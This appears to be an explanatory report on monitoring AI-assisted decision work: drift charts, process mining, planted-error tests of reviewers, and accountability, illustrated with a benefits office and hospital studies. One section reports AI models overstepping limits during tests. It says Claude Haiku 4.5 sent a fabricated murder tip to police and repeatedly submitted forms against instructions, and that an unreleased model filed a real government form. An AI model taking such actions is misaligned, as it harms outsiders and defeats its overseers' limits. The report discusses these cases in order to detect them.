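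If the office ran twenty charts at the sensitive setting, it would get about 27 false alarms a year, or one every two weeks, and they would take more than 1,000 staff hours. Staff may also stop taking alarms seriously. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites research in which people accepted fewer alerts as the same notifications were repeated. The office could use the sensitive setting for the one or two results that matter most, such as wrong refusals, and a cautious setting for the rest.

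### When the right answer is late or unknown

Rechecking 200 claims at nine minutes each takes 30 hours a week, and the results arrive only after the letters have gone out. Appeals take longer still. The office can chart other things on the same day, though each of them leaves something out:

| What to chart | What a change may mean | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as the share of claims with medical evidence | Different claims are arriving | Whether the AI handles them well |
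| The mix of outputs, such as the share of refusals | The AI or the claims have changed | Errors that leave the mix the same |
| Agreement, meaning drafts that caseworkers sign unaltered | The AI has changed, or staff are reading differently | Which of the two it is |
| Corrections, sorted by type | The AI has begun to fail in a new way | Errors that nobody noticed |
| Complaints and appeals | Errors are reaching claimants | Wrong grants, which nobody appeals |
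| A fixed set of old claims, run again on a schedule | The AI itself has changed | Changes in claims, rules or staff |

Charts of the output mix can react quickly because they use every claim instead of a sample. If 30% of a week's 5,000 drafts are normally refusals, the formula puts the limits at 28.1% and 31.9%, and a rise to 33% would very probably cross the upper limit in the first week. But those limits allow only for chance. Weeks also differ because a factory closes or a holiday delays employers' replies, so the chart would keep raising alarms about ordinary events. With large volumes, it is safer to base the limits on how much past weeks varied.

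The fixed set can reveal changes that the provider doesn't announce or doesn't know about. The office could run its 400 test claims every week and count how many decisions differ from the week before. Some will differ even if the AI hasn't changed. In Yorke's experiment, two runs of the same set-up disagreed on 2.78% of labels, which would be about 11 claims in 400, with an upper limit of about 21. A week with 35 changed decisions would be good evidence that the AI had changed, even if the model's name was the same. Somebody has to correct the set's answers when the rules change.

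The signals are more useful together. If results on the fixed set stay the same while refusals rise, the likely cause is a change in the claims or the surroundings, which is drift. If both change, the cause is probably the AI. If neither changes but caseworkers sign more drafts unaltered, the office should look at how carefully they are reading, which has to be measured separately.

Counting errors before and after the human check also helps locate a problem. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe an evaluation of a language model that advised staff in 16 Kenyan primary-care clinics. Reviewers found harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 patient visits, and 67 of them made it into the final notes. If the number of harmful recommendations rises, the AI is getting worse, but if only the number reaching the notes rises, the human check is getting worse.

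### Three charts for chest X-rays

Hospitals have gone furthest with this kind of monitoring, because they often can't oversee the makers of the AI tools they buy and often learn the true diagnosis late or never. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested a system that charts inputs, AI outputs and agreement between staff and AI. "Federated" means each hospital group processes its own images and shares only summary figures. The researchers simulated daily use by running 898 old chest X-rays at one British hospital group and 564 at another through two commercial AI tools. Results appeared on the monitoring screen after an average of 20 seconds.

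To monitor inputs, the system turned each X-ray into a set of numbers and flagged those furthest from the average. It flagged 78 of the 898 X-rays at the first site, and about 90% of those had a quality problem, such as a badly positioned patient. The count of 78 means little on its own, because the researchers set the threshold from the same images, a little above the 90th percentile, so the method would flag slightly under a tenth of almost any collection. The more useful result is that a radiographer could often have retaken the flagged images.

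For outputs, they used a risk-adjusted CUSUM, which allows for the kind of patient. A model fitted to the early X-rays estimated the probability, p, that the AI would report a given finding for a patient of that age and sex. To look for a doubling of the odds, each new X-ray then adds a score to the running total:

score = y × ln 2 − ln(1 + p)

Here y is 1 if the AI reports the finding and 0 if it doesn't. When the finding is unlikely (p = 4%), reporting it adds 0.65 and not reporting it subtracts 0.04. When p = 50%, reporting it adds only 0.29 and not reporting it subtracts 0.41. So a run of older patients with more disease doesn't set off an alarm. The benefits office could use the same method to allow for harder claims.

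Most findings stayed stable. One tool reported more cloudiness in the upper lungs and fewer cases of two aortic changes than expected, and the other reported more masses in the middle of the chest. Neither supplier updated its tool during the study. The four signals may reflect a different mix of patients, because the model adjusted only for age and sex, or they may be chance. The researchers set each chart's limit so that about 5% of 5,000 simulated stable runs would raise a false alarm. Forty such charts would produce two false alarms on average, and the researchers did not correct for the number of charts.

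Four readers at each site judged agreement by accepting or rejecting the AI's full list of findings for 18 X-rays at each of ten sessions over three months. At the first site, agreement started at about 72% and didn't rise. At the second, the fitted trend rose from about 70% to about 83%, more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.02). No reader's results crossed the limits of their own CUSUM chart.

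Rising agreement could reflect automation bias, or it could reflect good judgement by readers who were learning that the AI was usually right. The study had no correct diagnoses to compare with, so Luis and colleagues treat the trend as a reason to investigate. The sites also differed in other ways, as the first site's readers were experienced radiographers with time set aside for the sessions, while the second site's were trainee radiologists who fitted them around their clinical duties.

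The researchers also lost some monitoring data because the platform deleted raw records after 30 days. They tried to extract the second site's records too late, so the input and output charts cover only the first site. An office that may not discover a problem for two months needs to keep records for at least that long. Some of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, the company that makes the platform. The test used old images, so it can't show whether hospital staff would act on the alarms.

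In *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) examined 25 reviews of clinical AI. The reviews consistently recommended monitoring after release, but they offered no settled methods, alarm limits or responses, and little evidence from systems in routine use. Sebin and Karaman Sebin advise each organisation to set its limits in advance and to record who is responsible for each indicator, how often that person checks it and what they do when it crosses the limit. Nobody has yet tested their scheme in practice.

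### A model that got worse while its accuracy stayed the same

The US Veterans Health Administration scores more than five million patients for their risk of going into hospital or dying within 90 days, and has used the scores to decide who counts as high-risk. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, applied the same version of the model to the records of 2016 to 2020 and compared each year's scores with what happened to the patients:

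| | 2016 scores | 2020 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged as high-risk | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Overall accuracy | 89.9% | 89.9% |
| All patients who were admitted or died | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| Flagged patients who were admitted or died | 18.3% | 14.3% |

The model always flags the top tenth of patients, so when fewer patients are admitted or die, more of the flags are wrong. There were 18,288 more false positives by the end. Overall accuracy stayed the same because a fall in missed cases offset the extra false positives. Charts of accuracy or the number of flags would not have shown the change.

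A quality measure that depended on the flags also did not reveal the problem. The share of high-risk patients who received a palliative care visit was 2.9% in 2018 and 2.8% in 2020. But the share of visited patients who were neither admitted nor died within the 90 days rose from 61% to 69%.

Nearly all of the decline came after 2018. Kolla and colleagues found no significant change before the COVID-19 pandemic and a sharp one as it began, when hospital visits, remote appointments and blood tests all changed. They list 19 inputs that shifted, and a chart of these could have given a warning before the 90 days were up. It wouldn't have shown how to fix the drift, since leaving the shifted inputs out of the model didn't reduce it. Some of the extra false positives may have been patients who were just as ill as before but stayed away from hospital during the pandemic.

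An organisation can fix the monitor by charting the number that the decision depends on. For a model that chooses whom to help, that is the share of flagged people who needed help. For the benefits office, it is the error rate among refusals, measured separately from grants. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* takes a similar approach with a readmission model in live use at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, comparing the number of readmissions each month with the number the model predicted. That count is incomplete because the hospital can't see patients who are readmitted to a different hospital.

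### Rebuilding the path of each case

All of these charts track results, but a process can change while its results still look normal. Process mining reconstructs what happened to each case from the records that computer systems already keep. It needs a log in which every entry has a case number, an activity and a time, and preferably a note of who or what performed the activity. Software sorts each case's entries by time to find its path, then counts how often each activity directly follows another. The result is a map of the process as people and machines actually carry it out.

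The next step, conformance checking, compares those paths with the designed one. For the benefits office, an invented week of 5,000 claims might look like this:

| Path | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| As designed | 84% |
| AI suggested questions, but nobody sent them | 7% |
| AI wrote a second draft after the caseworker had read the first | 5% |
| Caseworker signed without opening the file | 3% |
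| Letter went out before the signature | 1% |

Some departures are harmless or sensible. A second draft is right when an employer replies late, and a caseworker may have a good reason not to send a question. But the 50 letters that went out unsigned are a fault whatever they contain, and staff can find them in the log without knowing the right decision in each case. The office can also put each share on a control chart. A jump in second drafts after a quiet month might be the first sign that the AI has started to leave something out.

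The map contains only what the systems record. If a caseworker settles a doubt by asking a colleague, the log shows only a pause. Screen recordings like those Wang and colleagues made of freelancers capture more, but they suit a paid study better than a workplace.

Path analysis is both more useful and harder with AI agents, because they choose their own steps. In Rabanser and colleagues' tests, a newer Google model improved more in the consistency of its results than in the consistency of its paths and costs. An office that treated every unusual path as a fault would have far too many cases to investigate.

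Charting only the few steps that matter is more practical. Suppose the agent that drafts decisions normally reads the file, looks up the rule on quitting, looks up the medical exception and then writes. If it begins to skip the medical exception in some claims, most of its decisions will still be right, since most claimants who mention their health don't qualify for the exception. If 400 claims a week contain medical evidence and the agent normally looks up the exception in 95% of them, the lower limit on a control chart is 91.7%. A fall to 85% would almost certainly put the weekly rate below that limit within a week, while the quality team's sample might contain only one or two wrong refusals caused by the skipped step.

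### A false tip that took ten weeks to find

On the night of July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a made-up tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. The model was in an automated test in which it invented and carried out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The message described seeing someone who matched "the description" in the area, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the page contained no description of a suspect. The instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit filling in forms.

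The website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. Anthropic discovered it on September 28, 72 days later, and told the police on October 7, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

Most of the monitoring described above would have missed the false tip. A control chart or CUSUM tracks a rate, and one false tip among many test runs doesn't move a rate. A fixed test set detects changes in the model, and there is no sign that this model had changed. Reading a random 1% of the runs would have had a 99% chance of missing this one. Anthropic couldn't have relied on complaints either, because the police didn't know about the tip until the company told them.

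A conformance check on the log of the model's actions would have caught this, probably the same night. The check needs a short list of actions that affect people outside the organisation, such as submitting a form, sending a message or making a payment, and an alert whenever the log contains one that nobody has approved. Anthropic had the evidence, since it later described the case from the record of the run. The same check would have caught two other incidents that Search Engine Journal describes. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form several times despite instructions to stop before the last step. In the other, an unreleased model submitted a real government form after losing access to the practice copy.

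Such a rule has to be narrow enough that people keep reading its alerts. Running a search also submits a form, so alerts for every form would make the important ones easy to miss. The rule could start with free-text messages to police, courts, hospitals and government offices. Ideally, the system would hold these messages until a person approves them, because an alert sent afterwards can only shorten the time a false tip stays in a police file.

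According to the Russian-language report *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026), Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations and added automatic checks, which blocked every reported incident when the company tried them. That is a weak test because the company already knew about those incidents. Anthropic describes the incidents' real-world impact as minimal in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

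Nine of the 81 days between the tip and the call to the police came after Anthropic had found it, so better detection wouldn't have shortened those nine days. An organisation also needs a deadline for telling the people affected, and someone responsible for meeting it.

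## How can an organisation tell whether staff are still checking properly?

When caseworkers start signing more of the AI's drafts unaltered, either the drafts have improved or the caseworkers are reading them less carefully. The override rate, the share of drafts that caseworkers correct or reject, can't show which, because it depends on both:

override rate = p × c + (1 − p) × f

Here p is the AI's error rate, c is the catch rate, and f is the share of correct drafts that caseworkers object to by mistake. With f at 2%, an invented example looks like this:

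| Situation | AI's error rate | Catch rate | Override rate | Wrong letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10% | 60% | 7.8% | 4.0% |
| The AI improves | 5% | 60% | 4.9% | 2.0% |
| Staff read less carefully | 10% | 31% | 4.9% | 6.9% |

The override rate falls by the same amount in both cases, but the office with less careful staff sends more than three times as many wrong letters. The quality team's random recheck of decided claims would show the difference, but only after some weeks. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies keep a fuller record of whether people reviewed each output, how much AI helped them, and what defects were found later.

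Comparing hours within a day gives a quicker answer, because the AI version usually stays the same all day. If the office hands out claims at random, a fall in overrides through the afternoon probably comes from the staff. Mitchell and colleagues suggest a similar comparison by difficulty, since a reviewer who disagrees with the AI less often as the work gets more complex may have stopped thinking it through. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) recommends that hospitals track override patterns alongside the number of alerts, the time staff take to act and patient outcomes.

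Time per case is an unreliable measure for other reasons. Mitchell and colleagues treat it as a warning sign when reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or when complex work takes no longer to review than simple work. But people also get faster with experience, and a file can stay open while the caseworker does something else. Requiring a minimum reading time wouldn't necessarily help. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites research on difficult visual searches in which making people search for longer didn't reduce the number of targets they missed.

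### Asking staff about workload and awareness

The most common workload questionnaire is NASA's Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. People rate a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how well they think they did. In the full version, they also compare the scales in pairs to show which mattered most, and their answers weight the overall score.

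A sharp rise in reported time pressure after the AI starts producing more drafts is a useful warning that staff may be skimming. A low time-pressure score is harder to interpret, because a caseworker who signs drafts without reading them may also feel little pressure. The performance scale records only what people believe about their work, and those beliefs were a poor guide in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues.

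Situation-awareness probes test what staff know, not their opinions. In the best-known method, which the engineer Mica Endsley developed for pilots, the researcher freezes a simulation, blanks the screens and asks the pilot what is going on. The benefits office could hide the file just before a caseworker signs and ask what reason the employer gave for the dismissal, or which document is missing. The questions must be about facts that the draft leaves out, because a caseworker who read only the draft could answer any others.

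Probes interrupt the work, and staff may memorise what the office tends to ask. Probes also can't identify a caseworker who knows the facts but defers to the AI, or one whose skills have faded. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) describe deference and skill loss as different problems and propose detection tests that can measure both.

### Comparing reliance on right and wrong advice

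A caseworker who accepts 95% of correct drafts and 40% of wrong ones can tell them apart. One who accepts 95% of both is adding nothing. Psychologists combine the two rates in a sensitivity index:

d′ = z(share of wrong drafts caught) − z(share of correct drafts objected to)

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 95% becomes 1.645. Suppose Ana catches 60% of wrong drafts and objects to 5% of correct ones, while Ben catches 75% and objects to 20%. Ana's d′ is 1.90 and Ben's is 1.52. Ben catches more errors because he objects more readily, but he is worse at telling good drafts from bad.

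Gan and Gan use the same index to test whether people add anything to an automated checker. Staff take the test with and without the checker, and the checker is tested alone. If staff and checker bring independent evidence, their squared d′ scores add up to the squared score for the two together. In one of Gan and Gan's examples, staff alone catch 50% of errors at a false-alarm rate of 5%, a squared score of 2.71. The checker alone has a squared score of 6.25, so it would catch about 80% at the same false-alarm rate. Together they should reach 8.96, or 91% of errors. If staff using the checker also caught only 80%, they would be adding nothing, either because they were deferring to it or because both relied on the same evidence.

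All these comparisons need enough drafts known to be wrong. If 5% of the AI's drafts are wrong, a random sample of 200 contains only about ten wrong ones.

### Planted errors at airports

The most direct way to measure staff's catch rate is to plant known mistakes in the work they check and count how many they find. The principle is older than airport screening. *One Year Later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, cites a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposed that AI companies measure how many planted flaws, such as a code change with a hidden back door, get past both their automated monitors and their human reviewers.

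Many airports test screeners every day with threat image projection. The X-ray system adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a real passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. When a screener presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added image; otherwise, staff search the bag.

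In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues tested whether screeners' scores on projected threats predict how well they find real prohibited items. They analysed 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, and compared the scores with results from covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found the item in 79% of 1,184 covert tests. A projection score one standard deviation higher was associated with nearly 50% higher odds of finding it. But screeners found projected threats more often than the items in the covert tests, so someone who scores 90% on projected threats probably finds fewer than 90% of real ones.

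The evidence that planted targets also improve detection is weaker. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists several remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried for missed rare targets, including working in pairs and forcing people to slow down. The only one that increased detection was mixing in short bursts in which targets were common and people learned at once whether they were right. In that experiment, as Chen and Howe describe it, volunteers searched 1,000 bag images, 2% of which contained a target, interrupted by ten bursts of 40 images, half of which contained one. The volunteers missed fewer rare targets but raised more false alarms, and their d′ hardly changed.

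Bursts worked better with professionals. In studies of airport screeners and of staff who examine cervical samples, they also raised d′. According to Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the screeners' improvement lasted into the next stretch of rare threats, but Chen and Howe say that the effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen images.

Chen and Howe tested whether planted targets could replace a second reader in breast screening. Volunteers looked for faint letters in one experiment and for blurred discs, standing in for tumours, in another. In one arrangement, two people read every image and a reviewer settled disagreements. In the other, one person read each image and spent the time saved on planted targets, which raised the share of images containing a target from 4% to 44%. The planted targets increased hits but apparently also false alarms,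 with no convincing gain in d′. Chen and Howe concluded they couldn't recommend a clinical trial. Each experiment had only seven pairs of first readers, none of them radiologists.

Airports plant far fewer targets than these experiments did, so the results don't show how much projection helps screeners find real threats. Buser and colleagues also mention that screeners who only ever see planted threats may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that nothing was planted in it.

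### What fifty planted errors can show

Suppose the benefits office plants 50 errors in a week and caseworkers find 40. The observed catch rate is 80%, but another 50 errors would have given a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, gives a range for the true rate:

range = [r + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(r(1 − r) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)] ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

Here r is the observed rate (0.8), n is the number of planted errors (50), and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, which gives a range of 67% to 89%. If caseworkers found 160 of 200 planted errors, the range would be 74% to 85%. A drop from 40 out of 50 one week to 35 out of 50 the next would not by itself be cause for alarm, since a difference that large arises by chance about one time in four.

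The office can use the catch rate to estimate how many real errors caseworkers missed. If they corrected 200 real errors that week, an 80% catch rate implies 250 in total, so they missed about 50. With the range of 67% to 89%, the number missed is between about 25 and 100, or 0.5% to 2% of the week's 5,000 letters. If the quality team's recheck instead finds errors in 4% of letters, the planted errors are probably easier to spot than the real ones.

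Judging individuals takes many more planted errors than judging a team. If ten caseworkers each get five planted errors and all have a true catch rate of 80%, there is a 45% chance that at least one will catch two or fewer. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* therefore recommends pooling a large amount of data before assessing anyone.

Buser and colleagues calculated how many projected threats each screener must see for their score to be reliable. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. Researchers usually want at least 0.7 for comparing groups and at least 0.8 when the score has consequences for the person. On average, the airport needed 125 projected threats per screener to reach 0.7, 214 to reach 0.8 and 481 to reach 0.9. A caseworker who checks 120 drafts a day, 2% of them planted,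 would take more than four months to check 214 planted drafts.

The measure also became less informative as scores rose. When the average hit rate approached 90%, most screeners had similar scores, and the number of threats needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the images, at least 10% of which the airport replaced each year.

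### Choosing realistic errors and removing them safely

Staff can sometimes tell that an error was planted. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found that about one projected image in six looked artificial, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. They had 83 screeners examine 600 of the airport's images and estimated that the miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7% without badly aligned threats, so the imperfect images made screeners look only slightly better than they were. The problem may be greater in other fields, as CREST, a British centre for security research, warns that convincing fakes may not yet be possible everywhere.

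The benefits office could copy its planted errors from mistakes that the quality team has found in real drafts. The planted errors should include omissions, such as a missing doctor's note, as well as wrong dates and citations. A clumsy deletion can leave a gap in the argument that no real draft would have, so somebody should smooth the text around it. As Gan and Gan point out, the results cover only the kinds of error the office thought to plant.

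A crime laboratory in Houston goes further and plants whole cases. Its quality division submitted 973 invented cases between 2015 and 2018, of which analysts completed 901 and recognised only 51 as tests (Hund, Neuman and colleagues, 2019, *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*). *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* explains that this kind of testing is possible because case managers stand between the analysts and the people requesting tests.

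Tests are harder to keep secret when colleagues run them. GAO's *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Congress's audit office, describes covert tests that local airport staff ran for the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). When an outside contractor repeated the tests at 40 airports, officers did worse. Officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret, and several airports had trouble finding testers the officers wouldn't recognise.

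The office has to be able to remove planted errors even when the caseworker misses them. If it alters real drafts, its software should keep a list of the altered ones, block any letters based on them whatever the caseworker decides, and return the original drafts for an ordinary check. Using invented claims avoids the risk to real claimants, but a colleague would have to play the employer in case the caseworker phones. The office also has to exclude planted errors from its charts of the AI's output and from any data it uses to improve the AI.

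### Watching the work and asking about near misses

An organisation can rarely tell from numbers why checking has become weaker. An observer who sits with caseworkers can see that they open the file only when a draft mentions medical evidence, or that they keep a private list of the AI's usual mistakes. Written records can also be far from practice. GAO reported that officers at nine of the ten airports it contacted signed a binder to confirm that they had read changes to procedures, but officers said this didn't ensure that they knew how to apply them.

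People are likely to take more care when they are being watched, and they may hide shortcuts that would get them into trouble, as the intensive care nurses did. Human Reliability therefore advises organisations to ask whether staff can talk openly about how they really work before designing an AI system around that work. This advice is based on a consultant's experience, not on a trial.

Wu, Ziems and colleagues (2026), in *When Does AI Augment Work?*, recommend keeping a regular written record of each workflow, including who can override the AI, which errors occurred, and how much time people spend checking and repairing its work. They argue that an AI system can appear to save time when it has only moved the effort to reviewers.

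Interviews are most useful soon after a near miss, such as an error that a caseworker caught just before the letter went out. The interviewer can go through the file with the caseworker and ask what first looked wrong, what nearly hid the error, and what would have revealed it sooner. Having the file to hand matters because, in interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who had accepted plausible AI output without checking it thoroughly recognised the lapse only afterwards.

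An interview is useful only if somebody acts on the findings. GAO found that the TSA analysed the reasons for failed covert tests every six months and sent recommendations to airports, but didn't track whether the airports had followed them.

### Practice without the AI, and rotation

The strongest evidence that skills fade without practice comes from outside office work. Besides the colonoscopy study, Gan and Gan cite simulator research in which pilots who relied on automation kept their physical control skills better than the mental skills that manual flying needs. Among 126 airline pilots, recent flying predicted performance on a manual landing approach better than total experience did. These studies don't prove that more practice would have prevented the decline.

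Some regulators already set minimums:

- US reactor operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. Those who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before they resume, and everyone takes an operating test each year.
- US airline pilots need three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type within the previous 90 days.
- At the time of GAO's report, US airport screeners who had been away from a screening duty for 15 days in a row had to retrain before doing it alone.

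An organisation may cut practice for sensible reasons as its tools improve. In Gan and Gan's simulation, a better automated checker makes each hour of human practice less valuable while the checker is working. The organisation with the weakest checker caught 86.8% of errors while the checker worked and 75.0% when it first failed. The organisation with the strongest checker had stopped routine practice, and its catch rate fell from 99.3% to 21.5% when the checker first failed.

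Retraining after a failure comes too late. If staff lose 10% of their skill each month and new training takes four months to have an effect, they have to start with 1.37 times the skill they will need at the end (1 ÷ 0.9³). These monthly figures are illustrative, but an office can estimate its own from repeated tests and training records.

No one has measured how many cases desk reviewers should still do from scratch. The skill formula in *The Institutional Window* gave answers from about a fifth to nine tenths, depending on its assumptions. Wu and colleagues say only that reviewers need enough substantial work and enough experience of AI failures, and that junior staff need routine cases to learn judgement. Gan and Gan suggest setting the minimum by results instead of hours. The benefits office could start with two claims a day for each caseworker, which would take 18 minutes, and raise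 the number if unaided performance fell.

Testing unaided performance also takes time. Gan and Gan estimate that a test with 100 wrong and 100 correct cases measures d′ with a standard error of about 0.25, so it could miss a small decline. Splitting the test among nine caseworkers gives each about 22 cases, but the result then describes the team and can't fairly be used to rank its members.

Some evidence supports rotation, mostly from airports. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, describes a study in which screeners with a high workload began to miss more projected threats after ten minutes. It adds that breaks generally restore performance in attention tasks. Screeners at the airport in Buser's study changed position about every 20 minutes. Caseworkers may tire at a different rate, because a claim takes minutes to read and a screening image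 takes seconds. Mitchell and colleagues recommend moving people between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, which would also give them practice, but they haven't tested this.

### When monitoring becomes surveillance

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that tracking reviewers is workplace surveillance, and that managers may later use the data to judge performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. If managers reward long reading times, staff will leave files open, and if they reward overrides, staff will make trivial corrections.

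Penalising people who override often would be worse, because it would teach staff to approve the AI's output without checking it. Scoring caseworkers by the share of their overrides that turn out to be right would be unfair, because that share falls as the AI improves, however careful they are. Paying a bonus for each planted error found, as Yin and colleagues proposed, would raise effort in their model, but with five planted errors per caseworker, the payments would depend largely on luck.

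Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their projection scores. European Union rules instead require extra training for those who score below a threshold, and the TSA had a similar rule. The TSA's rule depended on complete records, but in one year nearly 14% of US airports reported no projection results. Houston's laboratory uses its planted cases to test the whole process, from the arrival of the evidence to the report.

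The TSA also changed the annual skills test that officers must pass to keep their jobs, after officers said that parts of it caused needless anxiety and affected their performance. It spread the test over the year, moved the practical parts from a classroom to a realistic checkpoint, and allowed up to two practice runs. Pass rates rose in 2015, and officials credited the changes. Practice runs make a test easier to pass, though, so the rise doesn't prove that officers became better at the job.

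Mitchell and colleagues recommend dropping output targets that discourage scrutiny, and keeping the reviewer's job separate from the job of anyone who benefits when a draft is approved. Before planting the first error, the benefits office could also tell staff that planted errors exist and roughly how common they are, and promise to report results by team, offer training before any penalty, and delete individual records after a fixed period. These are sensible precautions, but nobody has yet shown that they make staff check more carefully.

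## Who is responsible when the shared work goes wrong?

Suppose the AI drafts a refusal that leaves out a doctor's note, a caseworker signs it, and the claimant falls behind on the rent before winning an appeal. Someone who asks who is responsible could be asking four different things:

- Who did the step? The AI wrote the draft.
- Who approved it? The caseworker signed it.
- Who answers for the result? Somebody has to explain the mistake to the claimant, correct it and keep it from happening again. The caseworker can do only part of this.
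- Who pays for the harm? At first the claimant does. The agency pays the missing benefit after the appeal, but it may not cover late fees or a lost flat.

An office that records only the signature can end up treating it as the answer to all four.

### Approval without the power to refuse

A signature means little if the caseworker had no real chance to reject the draft. If the office wants five caseworkers to sign all 1,000 drafts a day, and each can read closely for six hours, they have 1.8 minutes per draft, but a proper check takes three. They may also lack information, for example if the draft arrives without the file passages that support it. They lack authority if a supervisor questions every rejection but never an approval.

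Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 workers in the United States about the AI systems they used. The six doctors weighed the AI's suggestions and made the final decision. The five bank employees had to explain loan decisions that a system had made. One said of refused customers, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." Two had seen refusals that ignored the reason for a bankruptcy, such as a natural disaster, but the system gave them little way to correct the decision. In a third group, a recruiting director said that staff who disagreed with the AI's recommendation had to explain themselves to the team, while those who followed it did not.

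Lee and colleagues call this mismatch "accountability-authority asymmetry". The groups worked in different fields with different systems, so the interviews can't show how much of the contrast comes from the division of authority. But they suggest how a job can change unnoticed. A caseworker who starts in the doctors' position moves towards the bankers' as the time for each draft shrinks, while the written procedure stays the same.

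### The moral crumple zone

When shared work goes wrong, the person nearest the machine can get most of the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes this pattern, based on several well-known accidents with automated systems and the press coverage of them. A moral crumple zone is a person who absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

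*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) discusses a 2018 crash in which one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian. The operator was supposed to keep both hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake, and had gone 19 minutes with nothing to do. The car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software had no category for someone crossing the road away from a crossing, and it spent 4.1 seconds misclassifying her. It warned the operator with 0.2 seconds left. The operator, who had been looking down, allegedly at a phone, was the only person to face criminal liability.

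The operator was also at fault, since someone watching the road might have braked in time. But Uber had designed a job that few people could do well for long, and investigators criticised its safety culture.

Chiodo and colleagues sort human-in-the-loop arrangements by what the person's input can change:

- In trivial monitoring, the person can only let the process run or stop it.
- In endpoint action, the person gives one answer at the end, and that answer is the result.
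- In involved interaction, the person and the AI pass work back and forth, and each input affects what comes next.

These categories come from the theory of computation, which classifies programs by how they use answers from an outside source. A question to the person counts only if different answers could lead to different results. A caseworker who can only sign or reject a draft is therefore a monitor, while one who can rewrite the decision takes endpoint action. The benefits office falls between endpoint action and involved interaction, because its caseworkers also choose the questions at step 3.

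The same paper lists five places where a failure can start. Applied to the benefits office, they might look like this:

| Where the failure starts | Example | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | A new version leaves out doctors' notes | The provider, and whoever approved the version |
| The process | Caseworkers have 1.8 minutes per draft | The manager who sets staffing |
| The screen | The draft hides the passages behind it | The team that designed the screen |
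| The person | A tired caseworker signs without opening the file | The caseworker, and whoever sets the shifts |
| Outside pressure | A new law takes effect before anyone can test the AI on it | Lawmakers |

The caseworker appears in only one row, and shares it.

Chiodo and colleagues prefer involved interaction because it gives people more chances to notice problems, but they argue that it has an unavoidable drawback. The more the person and the AI influence each other, the harder it is to trace an error to either. If a caseworker chose the questions, the AI drafted from the answers and the caseworker rewrote half the draft, even a full log might not show why the doctor's note was left out. An office could rerun the claim with different questions, but it would need many reruns because the AI's output varies from run to run. The office can still decide in advance who will answer for the result,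 even if it can't find the cause of every error.

### Dividing blame by cause

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, offer a way to divide blame. They first judge the decision to use AI at all:

blame = the larger of 0 and [P(error with person and AI) − P(error with person alone)]

If the office's AI gets 10% of drafts wrong and caseworkers catch 60% of those errors, 4% of letters are wrong. Staff working without the AI get 2% wrong, so the blame is the difference, 0.02. Qi and colleagues then reduce this figure if the new arrangement is cheaper. That step is hard to defend in a benefits office, where the agency keeps the savings and claimants suffer the extra errors.

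For a single error, they consider whether a person working alone would have made it too, and whether the AI flagged the case for a person:

| | The AI flagged the case | The AI did not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| A person alone would also have been wrong | The person who decided | The AI and whoever designed the flagging rule |
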